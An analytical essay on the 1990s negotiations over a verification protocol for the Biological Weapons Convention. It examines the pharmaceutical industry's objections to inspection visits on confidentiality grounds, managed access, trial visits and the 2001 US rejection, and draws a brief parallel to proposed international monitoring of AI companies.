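# Confidential Business Information and Arms Control Inspections: The Pharmaceutical Industry's Objections in the 1990s and AI Companies' Today

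## The Biological Weapons Convention and the visits proposed for it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. From 1995 to 2001 its member states negotiated a legally binding addition, known as the protocol, that would have required them to report relevant laboratories and factories and admit international inspectors to some of them. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of the large US drug companies, opposed routine visits because visitors might learn trade secrets. The United States rejected the text in 2001, and states never adopted it. Proposals for international monitoring of AI development raise a similar worry that a monitor who can check what a company is doing may also learn what makes its products valuable.

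### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and 140 states had joined by the time *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) reviewed the protocol talks. What the treaty bans depends on purpose. A state may not produce microbes or toxins of a kind or in an amount that peaceful work does not justify, but it may grow the same organisms for medicine or for defence against attack.

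That wording makes compliance hard to judge from outside. The equipment for growing biological agents is essentially the same as the equipment for making vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yogurt. Tucker gives the example of the vaccine against botulinum toxin, whose manufacturer first produces a large quantity of the toxin and inactivates it with formaldehyde only late in the process. The size of a plant is also a poor guide, because chemical weapons require tons of material and a large plant, but a state could make a biological weapon quickly with far less material and modest equipment.

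The negotiators of 1972 left inspections out partly because of these difficulties and partly for political reasons. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection of its territory, and the United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, thought such weapons had too little military use to justify holding up a ban over inspections. The treaty, which Tucker called a "gentleman's agreement", instead lets a state that suspects another of cheating complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. As of 1998 the Council had never opened one.

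### From expert study to draft protocol

The question of verification reopened in the early 1990s, when the Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme and governments were close to finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty with a detailed inspection system. In 1991 the BWC's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group evaluated 21 measures and reported in September 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the BWC, though some of the technology had shortcomings (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, 2022).

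A special conference in September 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all member states, to draft a binding instrument. Its mandate already addressed the industry's main concern by requiring measures to be "designed to protect sensitive commercial proprietary information and legitimate national security needs". Measures also had to avoid harming research, international cooperation and industrial development. A working paper from the same conference had paired the protection of such information with the treaty's "effective verification needs". The mandate's sentence on protection doesn't mention verification, so negotiators had to decide how far to limit secrecy when the two conflicted.

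The Ad Hoc Group began work in January 1995 with delegates from more than 50 countries, and spent its first two years largely on theory. In July 1997 its chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a consolidated draft that diplomats called the rolling text. By the end of September it ran to 253 pages. Delegations put square brackets around any word, number or section they had not agreed on, so a bracketed figure in these drafts is a proposal, and two bracketed figures side by side are rival proposals.

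Random visits to declared sites divided the negotiators more than almost anything else. Most European states, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa wanted them. The United States, Japan and Russia did not. Even the vocabulary was contested: Wilson (1999), in *The BTWC Protocol*, reports that delegates avoided the word "verification", apparently because some states, the United States among them, thought it promised more certainty than inspectors could deliver. (BTWC is another abbreviation for the BWC.)

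The gap narrowed in September 1999, when the Non-Aligned Movement, a large caucus of mostly developing countries, and several other states proposed a package of different visits. Pearson (1999), in *Visits*, read the proposal as a sign that the vast majority of negotiating states now accepted visits in principle. But the proposal left open whether random visits would reach every declared site or only biodefence facilities and laboratories at the highest level of biological containment. This mattered greatly to drug companies because the narrower option would have spared most commercial plants. Brugger (2000), in *Official BWC Ad Hoc Group Continues Work Without Substantial Progress*, found no substantial progress on removing brackets from the wider text at the March 2000 session, and the last version of the rolling text still had more than 1,000 pairs of brackets.

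The treaty still had no inspections a quarter of a century later. In October 2025 its members were discussing the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which contains conclusions and recommendations meant for the treaty's next review conference.

### Declarations

The protocol was to rest on declarations, in which each state would regularly report the sites and activities that the protocol covered. Dando's *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, a University of Bradford briefing paper on the draft of July 1998, gives the fullest account of what these meant for companies. A state would have had to declare sites that produced vaccines, housed maximum-containment laboratories or worked with listed microbes or toxins. It would also have had to declare sites that made other products by fermentation above a certain capacity. The negotiators had yet to settle that capacity,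 and one clause had both 100 and 1,000 litres in brackets. Plants used solely to make food, drink, soap, cosmetics or detergents were exempt.

The declaration form required little information that a competitor could use. Many of its 21 questions could be answered with yes, no or a range. A site would report, for example, whether it worked on vaccines or genetic modification, and whether its high-containment rooms covered up to 30, up to 100 or more than 100 square metres. Every member state was to receive the declarations, so the drafters intended the forms to avoid proprietary information altogether. The dispute with industry was about what would happen after a state had filed its declarations.

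### What would bring inspectors to a site

For a transparency visit, the staff of a new international organisation would pick a declared site at random, without needing to suspect a violation. A team would go there to encourage accurate declarations and to learn what such sites do. Earlier drafts call these random visits. Supporters argued that without them, the safest place for a weapons programme would be inside a legitimate one, where its equipment and purchases would attract no notice. Visits would make declared sites risky, and a cheat who moved to a secret site would have to conceal the whole operation, since any sign of it could prompt an investigation. Opponents replied that a competent violator could use a declared plant without visitors noticing anything, and that violations were far more likely at secret sites.

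A clarification visit would start from a problem in a declaration, such as an ambiguity or an apparent omission. Under the steps proposed in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999), the state would have 20 days to answer a written request. If its answer was unsatisfactory, its representatives would meet the organisation's staff for up to 48 hours. The state could then invite a visit. If it did not, the organisation's Executive Council might order one by a two-thirds majority, though several delegations objected to any compulsory visit of this kind. Delegations also disagreed over whether the procedure could cover sites that a state had never declared.

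A challenge investigation, by contrast, required an allegation that a state had broken the treaty. Under the March 1998 text in the *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1998), any member state could request one over a specific concern. Investigators would visit either the area of an alleged use of a biological weapon or a suspect facility. At a facility they would have up to 84 hours, and they could log traffic at the exits and inspect departing vehicles. Nearly all delegations accepted the need for such investigations but differed on how to start them. Under a "red-light" rule, an investigation would go ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop it, while a "green-light" rule would require the council's approval first. The United States favoured the green-light rule to guard against frivolous or abusive requests.

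States could also invite visits, for instance to get help with their paperwork. These visits raised no comparable difficulty, because they happened only if the host asked for them.

### The expected number and size of visits

Some of the figures that circulated in 1998 came from the draft, and others were Dando's own estimates or those of colleagues at Bradford.

| Feature | Figure in 1998 | Standing |
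|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Tens per country, 1,600 to 3,200 worldwide | Estimate; no figure in the draft |
| Visits and investigations per year | About 100 worldwide | Estimate; the draft has only "a limited number" of random visits |
| Size of a visiting team | At most 4 or 6 people | Both numbers in brackets |
| Length of a random visit | At most 48 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it | Number in brackets |
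| Sampling | Only if the site offers it, with site staff taking the samples | In the draft; the clause was in brackets in 1999 |

In 1999 the delegations were still far apart on the number of visits. One negotiating text listed 20, 50, 60 and 100 as alternative limits on transparency visits per year, and by October the alternatives for visits of all kinds were 30, 75 or 140, again in brackets. Proposals for team size were converging on four or five. The Bradford figure of 100 a year was within the range under negotiation, but the delegations had not agreed to it.

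Under Dando's assumptions, a company would rarely have been visited. Biodefence sites would receive about 20 of the 100 visits a year, leaving about 80 for all other declared sites, or one per member state every two years. Spread evenly over 1,600 to 3,200 sites, 80 visits a year would reach each site about once in 20 to 40 years. Dando supported the protocol and wrote to reassure industry, so these assumptions should be treated with some caution. The count of sites drew on surveys made largely by developed countries, and it assumed declaration rules that had not yet been agreed. A fermenter threshold of 100 litres, for example, would cover more plants than one of 1,000. Even so, the number of visits depended mainly on the organisation's budget and staff, and none of the proposed totals would have made visits to a given plant frequent.

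Keeping visits rare limits how much staff time, preparation and interrupted work they require of companies. It does much less to protect secrets, since a competitor needs to learn a secret only once and a single visit could reveal it. To address that risk, the negotiators relied on rules about what visitors could see.

### Managed access

Managed access is a set of rules that let the inspected side limit what inspectors see, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to answer their questions another way. Negotiators took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Dando, the July 1998 draft gave the visited state the right to:

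- remove sensitive papers from view;
- put covers over sensitive equipment, displays and stores;
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data;
- have the team choose a given number or percentage of buildings, rooms or documents at random, in place of seeing them all;
- limit the time that visitors spend in an area and the angle from which they view it;
- in exceptional cases, limit how many team members may enter.

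The list was open-ended, so a host could propose other measures. The host could also identify products and processes in which it had a proprietary interest and ask for the strictest protection of anything it disclosed about them.

The duty that came with the right to restrict access is clearest in the 1999 proposals. The visited state would decide what access to give during a transparency visit, but it would have to provide enough for the team to fulfil its mandate. Where it restricted access, it would have to make "every reasonable effort to provide alternative means". A company that would not show a production record might, for example, let the team interview the responsible manager or look at a less sensitive document on the same point. If the host refused to answer a question without giving a reason, the team could note the refusal in its report, although that clause was also in brackets.

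Further safeguards covered information leaving the site. The host could forbid photographs, and if it allowed them, its own representatives would operate the cameras. It would see the draft report and could have confidential material removed before other states received a copy. The organisation had to classify sensitive information, bind its staff to secrecy and maintain procedures for breaches. Some governments, including Pakistan, China and Russia, wanted tighter limits. Pakistan proposed "negotiated access", with zones that inspectors could not enter at all.

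On paper, these rules heavily favoured the host, at least for transparency visits. But covering a machine to protect confidential information also hid something that might have reassured the visitors, and an experienced visitor could still draw conclusions from the layout of a plant or the shape of a covered vessel.

### What the rules were meant to protect

Confidential business information is knowledge whose value to a company depends on competitors not having it. The negotiating documents call it commercial proprietary information. In a drug company it might be a genetically engineered production strain, the conditions that give a good yield from that strain, or the identity of a product still in development. Much of it has no bearing on whether the company is making weapons, but it is kept in the rooms and records that an inspector would want to examine.

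National security information is information whose disclosure would help a hostile state or armed group, such as a list of the agents that an army's detectors miss. It belongs mainly to governments and their contractors, and a leak harms a country's defences, whereas a leaked trade secret harms a firm's lead in the market. The drafts name the two kinds of information separately but protect them in much the same way. Under the drafts, the visited state identifies which information of either kind is confidential, so a company would have depended on its own government to press its claim. A government with military laboratories to protect had its own reasons to want limits on inspectors, regardless of what its drug companies thought.

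AI developers also hold confidential business information, and three assets matter most for international monitoring. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training data is the text, images and other material the model learns from, along with the developer's choices about what to collect, filter and combine. Algorithmic secrets are a developer's unpublished methods for building and training models.

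## Why the pharmaceutical industry opposed routine visits

PhRMA accepted declarations and challenge investigations but refused transparency and clarification visits, neither of which required an accusation. The clearest statement of this position is in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000), which PhRMA's representatives wrote with people who disagreed with them. The paper set out what PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, could both support. The Federation considered visits essential to an effective protocol, but the industry did not believe that their value outweighed the risk to confidential information and the sites' reputations.

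PhRMA accepted the other measures on the conditions that declarations contain no confidential business information and that a challenge investigation require approval from several nations under a green-light rule. It would also support educational visits if they were purely voluntary. *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), the House Committee on Government Reform's record of a September 2000 hearing, includes a summary of this public position by Roger Majak, an assistant secretary of commerce.

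The green-light condition could have made investigations rare, depending on how votes were counted. In the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998), Lynn Klotz and Mark Sims examined a proposal that would require three-quarters of the whole Executive Council to approve an investigation. Abstentions by 26 per cent of the members would block any investigation, regardless of the evidence. Abstentions in recent UN General Assembly votes had averaged about 20 per cent. The United States preferred to require only a simple majority of members present and voting.

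### The letter of July 1998

Three trade associations had already objected to clarification visits in July 1998, two years before the joint paper. Seachrist, writing for the news service BioWorld, reported that the presidents of PhRMA, the Biotechnology Industry Organization and the Animal Health Institute sent a letter of 24 July to the national security adviser, the commerce secretary and an under secretary of state in the Clinton administration. The year fits the order of events in Seachrist's account, since the Harvard Sussex Program records that the United States issued the working paper at issue on 9 July 1998, the day before the negotiating session closed, and that the next session was to open on 14 September.

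The associations asked the US delegation to withdraw its paper proposing clarification visits, and offered to help draft a replacement. They received no answer, and the paper went before the negotiators in September. Industry representatives called the proposed visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection". The description had some basis, because the paper let the new organisation's staff initiate a visit to a declared site, while a visit to an undeclared site would go to the Executive Council under the more permissive red-light rule. One industry source worried that misstating the number of fermenters, which no plant could guarantee exactly on a given day, might be enough to bring inspectors in.

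Officials had also told companies that spring that clarification visits were needed to defeat other countries' proposals for random visits. The letter pointed out that the US paper did not say clarification visits would replace random ones, so companies might end up with both. The 1999 negotiating text required steps before any compulsory visit, which partly addressed the complaint about the low hurdle, but PhRMA still opposed clarification visits in 2000.

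### What a visitor could learn

Majak told the House Committee on Government Reform that confidential information was more pervasive at biological sites than at chemical ones. The Commerce Department had by then hosted ten inspections of US chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Much of the information it found there was already public. The remaining secrets were often in a particular catalyst or production technique, which a plant could withhold fairly easily. Companies had published far less about biological production, and their secrets could be in the genetic material of a living organism.

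A company can spend years altering a bacterium to create a production strain that makes a drug in large amounts. A rival that obtained a few living cells of the strain could grow as many as it wanted in a nutrient broth, each carrying the altered genes. With a sample of a chemical catalyst, by contrast, the rival would have to work out its composition and then learn how to make it. A rival with the cells would still need to find good growing conditions and a way to purify the drug, and patents might keep it out of some markets, but it would have skipped what may be the most expensive part of the research.

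In a 1999 act quoted in Klotz and colleagues' article, Congress warned that "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment" and that its loss during arms control monitoring could cost billions of dollars. That figure is the worst case for a very valuable strain, and it doesn't show how likely a visit would be to cause such a loss.

Majak concluded that sampling at biological sites was "out of the question", and the negotiators largely met that concern. The 1998 draft made sampling voluntary. *Allergic Reaction*, Rosenberg's 2001 defence of the protocol, reports that the chairman's compromise text of that year allowed no sampling in non-challenge visits, a restriction the United States had sought. Rosenberg chaired the Federation's working group on biological weapons and co-wrote the joint paper. Without sampling, the strain example is a weak argument against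 transparency visits, because visitors cannot learn a microbe's genes by looking at a closed vessel. The exclusion did not cover challenge investigations, so a strain would have been more exposed in the inspections that PhRMA accepted than in the visits it refused.

Companies had less control over what visitors could see. A visitor could estimate how much a plant can produce from the number and size of its fermenters, infer something about the process from the order of the purification equipment, and learn of an unannounced product from a label. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Taylor 1999), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that trained inspectors would recognise commercial secrets instantly, and that a secret becomes less secure with each person who has access to it.

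Rosenberg responds that visitors need to learn what a plant is capable of, and can judge whether that fits its stated purpose without learning exactly what it is doing. This reduces what a company has to show but doesn't remove the risk, since an inspector who can tell whether equipment is suitable for making a vaccine can probably also make a good guess at how the vaccine is made.

Rosenberg also notes that drug companies already admit inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration and from countries that import their products, and considers those inspections far more intrusive than anything proposed for the protocol. So companies can tolerate knowledgeable outsiders, including foreign ones, inside their plants. But a company that admits a drug regulator gets to sell its medicine, and it would gain much less from admitting an arms inspector. Some industry experts thought the problem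 could be solved, and in 2004 CSIS, a Washington think tank, published their report on how to monitor commercial sites while protecting proprietary information.

### Whether visits would catch cheats

At a chemical plant, inspectors can compare the materials that go in with the products and waste that come out. If a large quantity of a chemical weapon ingredient is missing, the plant's operators have to explain where it went. Majak testified that this method, known as mass balance, does not work for organisms that grow and reproduce. A plant can grow a large batch of microbes from a small vial, and its purchases of nutrients do not show which organism consumed them.

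Industry officials told Seachrist that routine visits, which inspectors would schedule well in advance, were unlikely to uncover weapons production because the operator could flush the system with bleach. Modern biological plants can sterilise their equipment completely within hours, and do so for ordinary commercial reasons before they start a new product.

Taylor added that a government with a weapons programme would declare the incriminating rooms and documents confidential. This argument is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing trade secrets, because the rules that would let a weapons maker keep inspectors out of a room would let a drug company do the same. The two cases differ somewhat, since a violator can remove the evidence before a visit, while a drug company has to keep using its equipment and records. Still, if managed access can hide a weapons programme, there is less reason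 to fear that it will fail to protect a manufacturing process.

Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, argued that visits would be useful even if inspectors never found anything. According to Rosenberg, he reasoned that the chance of a visit would keep a violator from hiding weapons work in a commercial plant and force it into a riskier secret site.

The chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, made a related argument at the September 2000 hearing. He had taken part in inspections where the hosts were trying to maintain a cover story, and said that questions on site made it more likely that someone would slip up or say something inconsistent. A discrepancy would not prove a violation, but the United States could use it to decide where to direct its own intelligence. Mahley nodded when the subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, summed up the protocol as "it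 won't do much, but it's better than nothing".

MacEachin's argument is a good answer to the claim that visits are useless unless they catch someone. It is less clear how much visits would deter violators. A violator who trusted that bleach and covered equipment would hide the evidence might stay in the commercial plant despite the risk, and nobody could measure how often that would happen.

With challenge investigations alone, a violator could keep using a declared plant as cover until another state found grounds for an allegation. Rosenberg also noted that no state had requested a challenge inspection in the first four years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a permanent team that did nothing else would sit idle and lose its skills. Inspectors borrowed for each case might come from foreign competitors of the company under investigation, which would put its secrets at greater risk.

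The two sides also disagreed about how visits would affect declarations. An industry source told Seachrist that the threat of clarification visits would lead companies to declare as little as possible, while Rosenberg expected visits to make declarations more accurate. Which effect is more likely depends largely on whether an omission could trigger a visit. Mahley said that the United States insisted it should. If it could, a company would not be able to avoid inspectors just by declaring less.

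### Damage to a company's name

Majak considered a false alarm much more likely at a biological site than at a chemical one. Dangerous microbes occur in nature, and a freshly sterilised production line could mean either good hygiene or a cover-up. A company that depends on public trust in its medicines could suffer from the suspicion even if inspectors later cleared it. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (Woollett 1998), by PhRMA's biotechnology specialist, lists unwarranted damage to reputations among the association's main concerns, along with the loss of secrets and expensive new regulation. PhRMA insisted on due process and a presumption of innocence.

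This concern applies more to clarification visits, which begin with a doubt about a particular site, than to random transparency visits. At the hearing, Representative Mark Souder said that if inspectors went only to sites that had raised suspicion, a visit would make a company look suspect. He compared random visits to random tax audits, which carry less suspicion but still put pressure on the people audited.

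Majak also thought companies would benefit from a protocol that helped confirm that US plants had nothing to do with biological weapons, especially after an unexplained outbreak of disease. A challenge investigation would harm a company's reputation more than a random visit would, because it starts with an accusation. PhRMA nevertheless accepted such investigations, provided that other states first agreed that there was a case to investigate.

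### Who should decide what inspectors see

PhRMA wanted site managers, rather than the government, to decide how much access inspectors got at private plants in the United States. Klotz and colleagues argue that a plant's managers know what is confidential, what they can share and how else they might answer an inspector's question. They also cite the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches and seizures. PhRMA and the Federation agreed on five points for the US law that would put the protocol into effect:

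1. The protocol should clearly define the rules, rights, limits and obligations of managed access, and US law should support them.
2. Site managers should have the right to make managed access decisions at non-governmental sites.
3. Owners should help prepare and review declarations about their sites. The company and the government should both approve a declaration before it goes out, with a procedure for settling disagreements.
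4. Industry should help write the criteria for judging nominated inspectors, and the government should announce the nominations and invite comments.
5. The definition of confidential information should follow standard industry practice, and everyone taking part in a visit should be under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would not cover information that was already public, that inspectors could show they already had, or that they had rightfully received from someone else.

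The Federation supported all five points and still wanted visits, so they are better read as conditions for admitting inspectors than as reasons to keep them out. Under the second, a manager who refused too much could have left the US government, which the protocol would have bound, unable to show that it had made every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors. Officials were sometimes more cautious than managers. Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified that officials at chemical plant inspections had sometimes stepped in when a company was about to reveal more than it had to.

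According to the joint paper, adopting these points would ease industry's concerns and encourage further support for the protocol. PhRMA did not promise to accept visits in return.

### Weighing the risk against the benefit

The fear of losing secrets and the demand for site managers' control both concern secrecy. The industry also argued that visits could damage a company's name and would miss violators. PhRMA's conclusion depends on weighing these harms against the usefulness of visits, because secrecy alone would have been a reason to reject challenge investigations too. Such investigations would probably have been more intrusive than visits, but they would have started from evidence of a violation and so had a better chance of achieving something. Woollett called for an analysis of the costs and benefits of every part of the protocol, and warned that an overambitious protocol could come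 at the expense of new medicines.

If visits achieved nothing, even a very small chance of losing a valuable strain or process would be reason enough to refuse them. But if MacEachin was right that visits would deprive violators of commercial cover, the size of that chance matters, and the joint paper contains no estimate of it. Companies would also bear most of the risk, while the security benefit would be spread across many countries, so a company could have good reason to oppose a visit that was worthwhile for the public.

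Mahley made this assessment for the US government and supported a protocol because he judged that the terms Washington was seeking would not put proprietary information at serious risk. Those terms were already close to PhRMA's. Majak testified that the US position did not include routine or random visits, so Mahley's support did not extend to the stronger protocol that most European states wanted.

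PhRMA declined to testify at that hearing, and Shays said he hoped it would overcome its "timidity" at a later one. Majak had to rely on PhRMA's public statements to describe its views. The subcommittee therefore could not ask PhRMA how likely it thought a leak was, or why it would accept that risk in a challenge investigation but not in a random visit.

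## What trial visits and chemical plant inspections showed

PhRMA gave no estimate of how likely a visitor was to learn a trade secret, but by September 2000 there was some evidence on the question. More than a dozen governments had taken part in trial visits to biological sites, and international inspectors had been entering US chemical plants for several months. The hosts who described their experience generally thought they had protected their secrets. But these cases were few, and they provided little evidence about whether visits would catch a state making weapons.

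### Trial visits to biological sites

The US Defense Department ran one of the earliest trials in October 1995, at a US vaccine plant. Susan Koch, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told the House Committee on Government Reform that the trial had underscored the "unique challenges" of dealing with advanced biological technology that has both peaceful and military uses. She did not say in her spoken testimony how large the team was, how long the visit lasted or what the plant withheld.

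Three more reports reached the negotiators in July 1996, and Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, quotes the main findings of each. (Non-challenge visit was an early name for visits that involve no accusation.)

Brazil and the United Kingdom held a joint trial visit at the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo, a public institute that makes vaccines and antivenoms. The visitors compared the institute's declaration with what they found on site. The two governments reported that even a short visit gave the team a much better understanding of the institute's work, "without any detriment to any commercial concerns". The visit also gave the institute a chance to correct omissions and misunderstandings in its declaration. The trial is good evidence that visits can check declarations, but weaker evidence that they protect trade secrets, because a public institute probably has less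 to lose to competitors than a drug company.

Australia's trial came closer to PhRMA's concern because the host was a biotechnology company. The Australians wanted to know whether inspectors could verify a declaration, whether such inspections might deter violations, and how they would affect a commercial plant. The company used managed access, and the inspectors examined a random selection of its production records. Australia concluded that an inspection need not disrupt production or put confidential information at risk, and that routine inspections would "significantly deter violations by imposing a substantial risk of discovery". The trial gives less support to the conclusion about deterrence, which rested on the inspectors' professional judgment rather than measurement, because none of the trial's three aims required the company to hide a mock violation.

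Canada held its trial at a defence research establishment, where the information at risk was mostly military. The Canadians found that comparing data from different sources was the best way to clear up apparent discrepancies, and that a visit depended heavily on a well-designed declaration form.

Five further reports followed in 1998 and 1999:

- Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden's *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (1998) runs to five pages and is dated August 1998.
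- Austria (1998) reported on an international trial that it hosted on 10 and 11 August of that year.
- Iran's *Report of a national trial visit* (1999) concerns a plant producing vaccines and serum.
- Switzerland's *Report on a trial inspection based on a random visit* (1999) concerns a vaccine plant.
- Germany reported on two trial transparency visits in September 1999, according to the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

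The UN's listings for these five reports include no findings, so the six visits are not evidence for or against leaks. They do show that governments outside the United States could find vaccine and biopharmaceutical plants for trial visits.

The US government had more trouble arranging trials. Congress had ordered national trials, and Majak testified in September 2000 that the Commerce Department had nearly secured a private plant a few weeks earlier, but the plant was sold and the new owners were less willing to take part. Majak did not expect results in time for the November negotiating session. The Defense Department hoped to hold a first transparency visit exercise at one of its own sites in late 2000 or early 2001. Five years after its first trial, the United States was still looking for a company that would let it test the claim PhRMA's opposition depended on.

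### Inspections of US chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and gives inspectors regular access to plants that make or use certain chemicals. At some of these plants, inspectors may visit up to twice a year and have an automatic right to enter the site and specified areas of the declared plant. The BWC protocol would have given inspectors weaker rights and far fewer visits.

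The General Accounting Office visited the first seven US companies to go through a chemical inspection. Brock told the September 2000 hearing that the companies had worried most about confidential information. They screened documents before handing them over and covered equipment, and all seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. None reported bad publicity. Most had wanted to keep the inspection quiet, though one wanted to advertise it.

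According to Majak, inspectors sometimes asked for more than the treaty required, and Commerce Department staff on site helped the company to refuse. The staff would find out what the inspector was trying to establish and offer another way to do it. If an inspector wanted to examine a particular pipe, for example, the company might provide records of what flowed through it. Majak said that all ten inspections his department had hosted were completed without a finding of non-compliance, and that the department had never had to force a company to disclose anything.

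The reported costs ranged from about $6,000 to $107,000 per inspection, compared with a Commerce Department estimate of $54,000 for a typical one. The figures are rough because only two of the companies had accounting systems that could fully capture the costs, and the companies differed over whether to count lost production, outside lawyers and preparatory visits. Brock suspected that the totals were too low. Even so, they are small sums for a large drug company, although they might matter to a small biotechnology firm.

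Koch reported that international staff had carried out about 270 separate activities at the Defense Department's own sites by the end of August 2000, and that to the department's knowledge none had disclosed sensitive information. But about 160 of these were shift changes among monitors, who were typically stationed for three to six weeks at a time at plants that destroy chemical weapons. The remaining 110 or so were nearly all inspections of weapons stores and former weapons factories. These sites have military secrets to protect but few commercial ones, so the figure is better evidence of whether a prepared host can control inspectors than of the risk to a drug company.

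### What the evidence can support

The seven companies are a very small sample, as Brock stressed. If one inspection in ten leaked a secret, there would still be a 48 per cent chance of seeing no leaks in seven inspections (0.9 multiplied by itself seven times). The companies' satisfaction therefore rules out only a very high rate of leaks. A company might also fail to notice a leak. A visitor could work out a manufacturing step from the arrangement of the equipment without removing anything, and a competitor might not use the knowledge for years.

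Another weakness of the trial visits is that the hosts had agreed to take part, and several of the governments that ran the trials, including Australia, Canada and most of the Europeans, already wanted random visits in the protocol. These governments were judging a procedure they hoped would work, though that is no reason to dismiss their reports. A stricter test would have asked someone with a competitor's knowledge to reconstruct the company's process from what the visitors had seen. Nothing in the findings Pearson quotes suggests that any of the three 1996 trials did this.

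It is also hard to say how much the chemical record proves about biological plants. Inspectors at chemical plants had more access than visitors under the protocol would have had, which makes the absence of known leaks more impressive. But as Majak told the committee, secrets at a biological site are more widespread and harder to isolate. He still thought the chemical inspections confirmed that a fairly rigorous international system could work without revealing confidential business information, although the biological version would need its own design. Brock also thought the experience was somewhat relevant, because companies in both industries worried about secrets, publicity and cost.

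None of this shows that visits would detect violations, as supporters of the protocol acknowledged. In a 1996 paper that Pearson quotes, the European Union called the likelihood of finding concrete evidence of weapons work during a visit "low". It expected visitors to notice inconsistencies instead, such as staff giving different accounts of the same equipment, which could justify a closer look. The EU wanted to give only 24 hours' notice to catch violators unprepared, but even that might be too long for a plant that can sterilise its equipment within hours.

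The best evidence that repeated visits can find something comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and accept long-term monitoring by a body called UNSCOM. According to Pearson, UNSCOM was monitoring 86 biological sites and made more than 150 visits to them in six months. In April 1997 it reported that its resident team was still identifying sites with dual-use equipment that Iraq should have declared. So visits exposed false declarations by a government trying to deceive the inspectors. But UNSCOM's monitoring was much more intensive than the protocol's visits would have been. It made more visits to one country in half a year than the highest limit under negotiation in 1999 would have allowed worldwide in a full year. It also had aerial surveillance and a Security Council mandate, which the protocol's visitors would not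 have had.

The trials therefore suggest that a prepared host with government help could probably get through a visit without an obvious loss of secrets. This weakens the claim that visits and confidentiality are incompatible, but it does not establish how often leaks would occur or whether the security benefit would justify the risk.

Better trials were the obvious remedy. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called for more field trials in 2001. In 2004 CSIS followed a recommendation from an earlier group of industry experts and asked more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from US drug and biotechnology companies to draw up detailed plans for trial inspections. The earlier groups had challenged the common view that nobody could monitor the BWC effectively without compromising trade or defence secrets. Their alternative was still a hypothesis, and the new plans were meant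 to make it testable. The experts' work also shows that opinion within the industry was more varied than PhRMA's position suggested. By 2004, however, the negotiations that would have benefited most from the trials had been over for three years.

### The US rejection of July 2001

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, who had stayed on as chief US negotiator under the Bush administration, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not support the chairman's compromise text, even with changes. His main reasons were that the protocol would do little to detect or deter violations and would put national security information and confidential business information at risk. The US government also objected to the protocol's possible effects on biodefence and export controls.

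Mahley had already given the first reason in his written statement for the September 2000 hearing, where he said that the United States never expected the protocol to make the BWC "effectively verifiable". The US government used that phrase to mean high confidence of detecting a violation before it became a military threat. Mahley thought this standard was out of reach because a small biological weapons programme could be a serious threat and could appear and disappear quickly. He had supported the negotiations anyway for the modest benefits he described at that hearing, but by July 2001 the US government no longer thought those benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

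Much of the Defense Department's concern was about biodefence. Mahley estimated that the United States probably spent more on biodefence than the rest of the world combined, and the department planned to spend well over $5 billion on chemical and biological defence between 2002 and 2007. Declarations and visits might reveal which agents US forces could not detect or treat. Visitors to a national laboratory might also see secret work unrelated to biology. Yet Koch had testified that under the US negotiating position the protocol would protect such information at least as well as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, and at lower cost.

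Export controls were a separate dispute. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, describes the Australia Group as an informal arrangement among supplier countries to keep dual-use goods and technology out of chemical and biological weapons programmes. It was formed in the mid-1980s after private companies had sold Iraq the means to make poison gas. Some non-aligned states considered these controls discriminatory and wanted the protocol to guarantee access to biotechnology for peaceful use. Mahley told Congress that the United States would not accept such a guarantee because states with weapons programmes could use it too. Better managed access would not have removed this objection, because it did not concern inspectors learning trade secrets.

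Researchers at the University of Bradford, who had supported the protocol throughout the talks, responded in August 2001 that the US decision was a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. They had made much of the case for this view in earlier papers, in which Dando emphasised how limited the visits would be and Pearson concluded that their advantages far outweighed the disadvantages. On this view, it made little sense to reject the protocol for not providing a level of certainty that its supporters had never promised.

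The Bradford argument is strong against the first US reason and reasonably strong against the third, given the chemical record. It is weaker on biodefence, where the United States had more to expose than any other country. The assurances that Mahley and Koch gave in 2000 also applied only to the terms the United States was seeking, which did not include random visits, whereas the chairman's text did. An official could consistently have accepted the US terms and rejected the chairman's text.

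### How much the industry's objection counted

Confidential business information was one of the stated reasons for the rejection, and the industry had good access to the officials who made policy. Majak told the committee that the Commerce Department had an industry advisory group, and that the US government was responding to PhRMA's position on declarations, visits and challenge investigations. He also described industry support as necessary. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, and an organised campaign by the drug companies could have made that approval very difficult to get.

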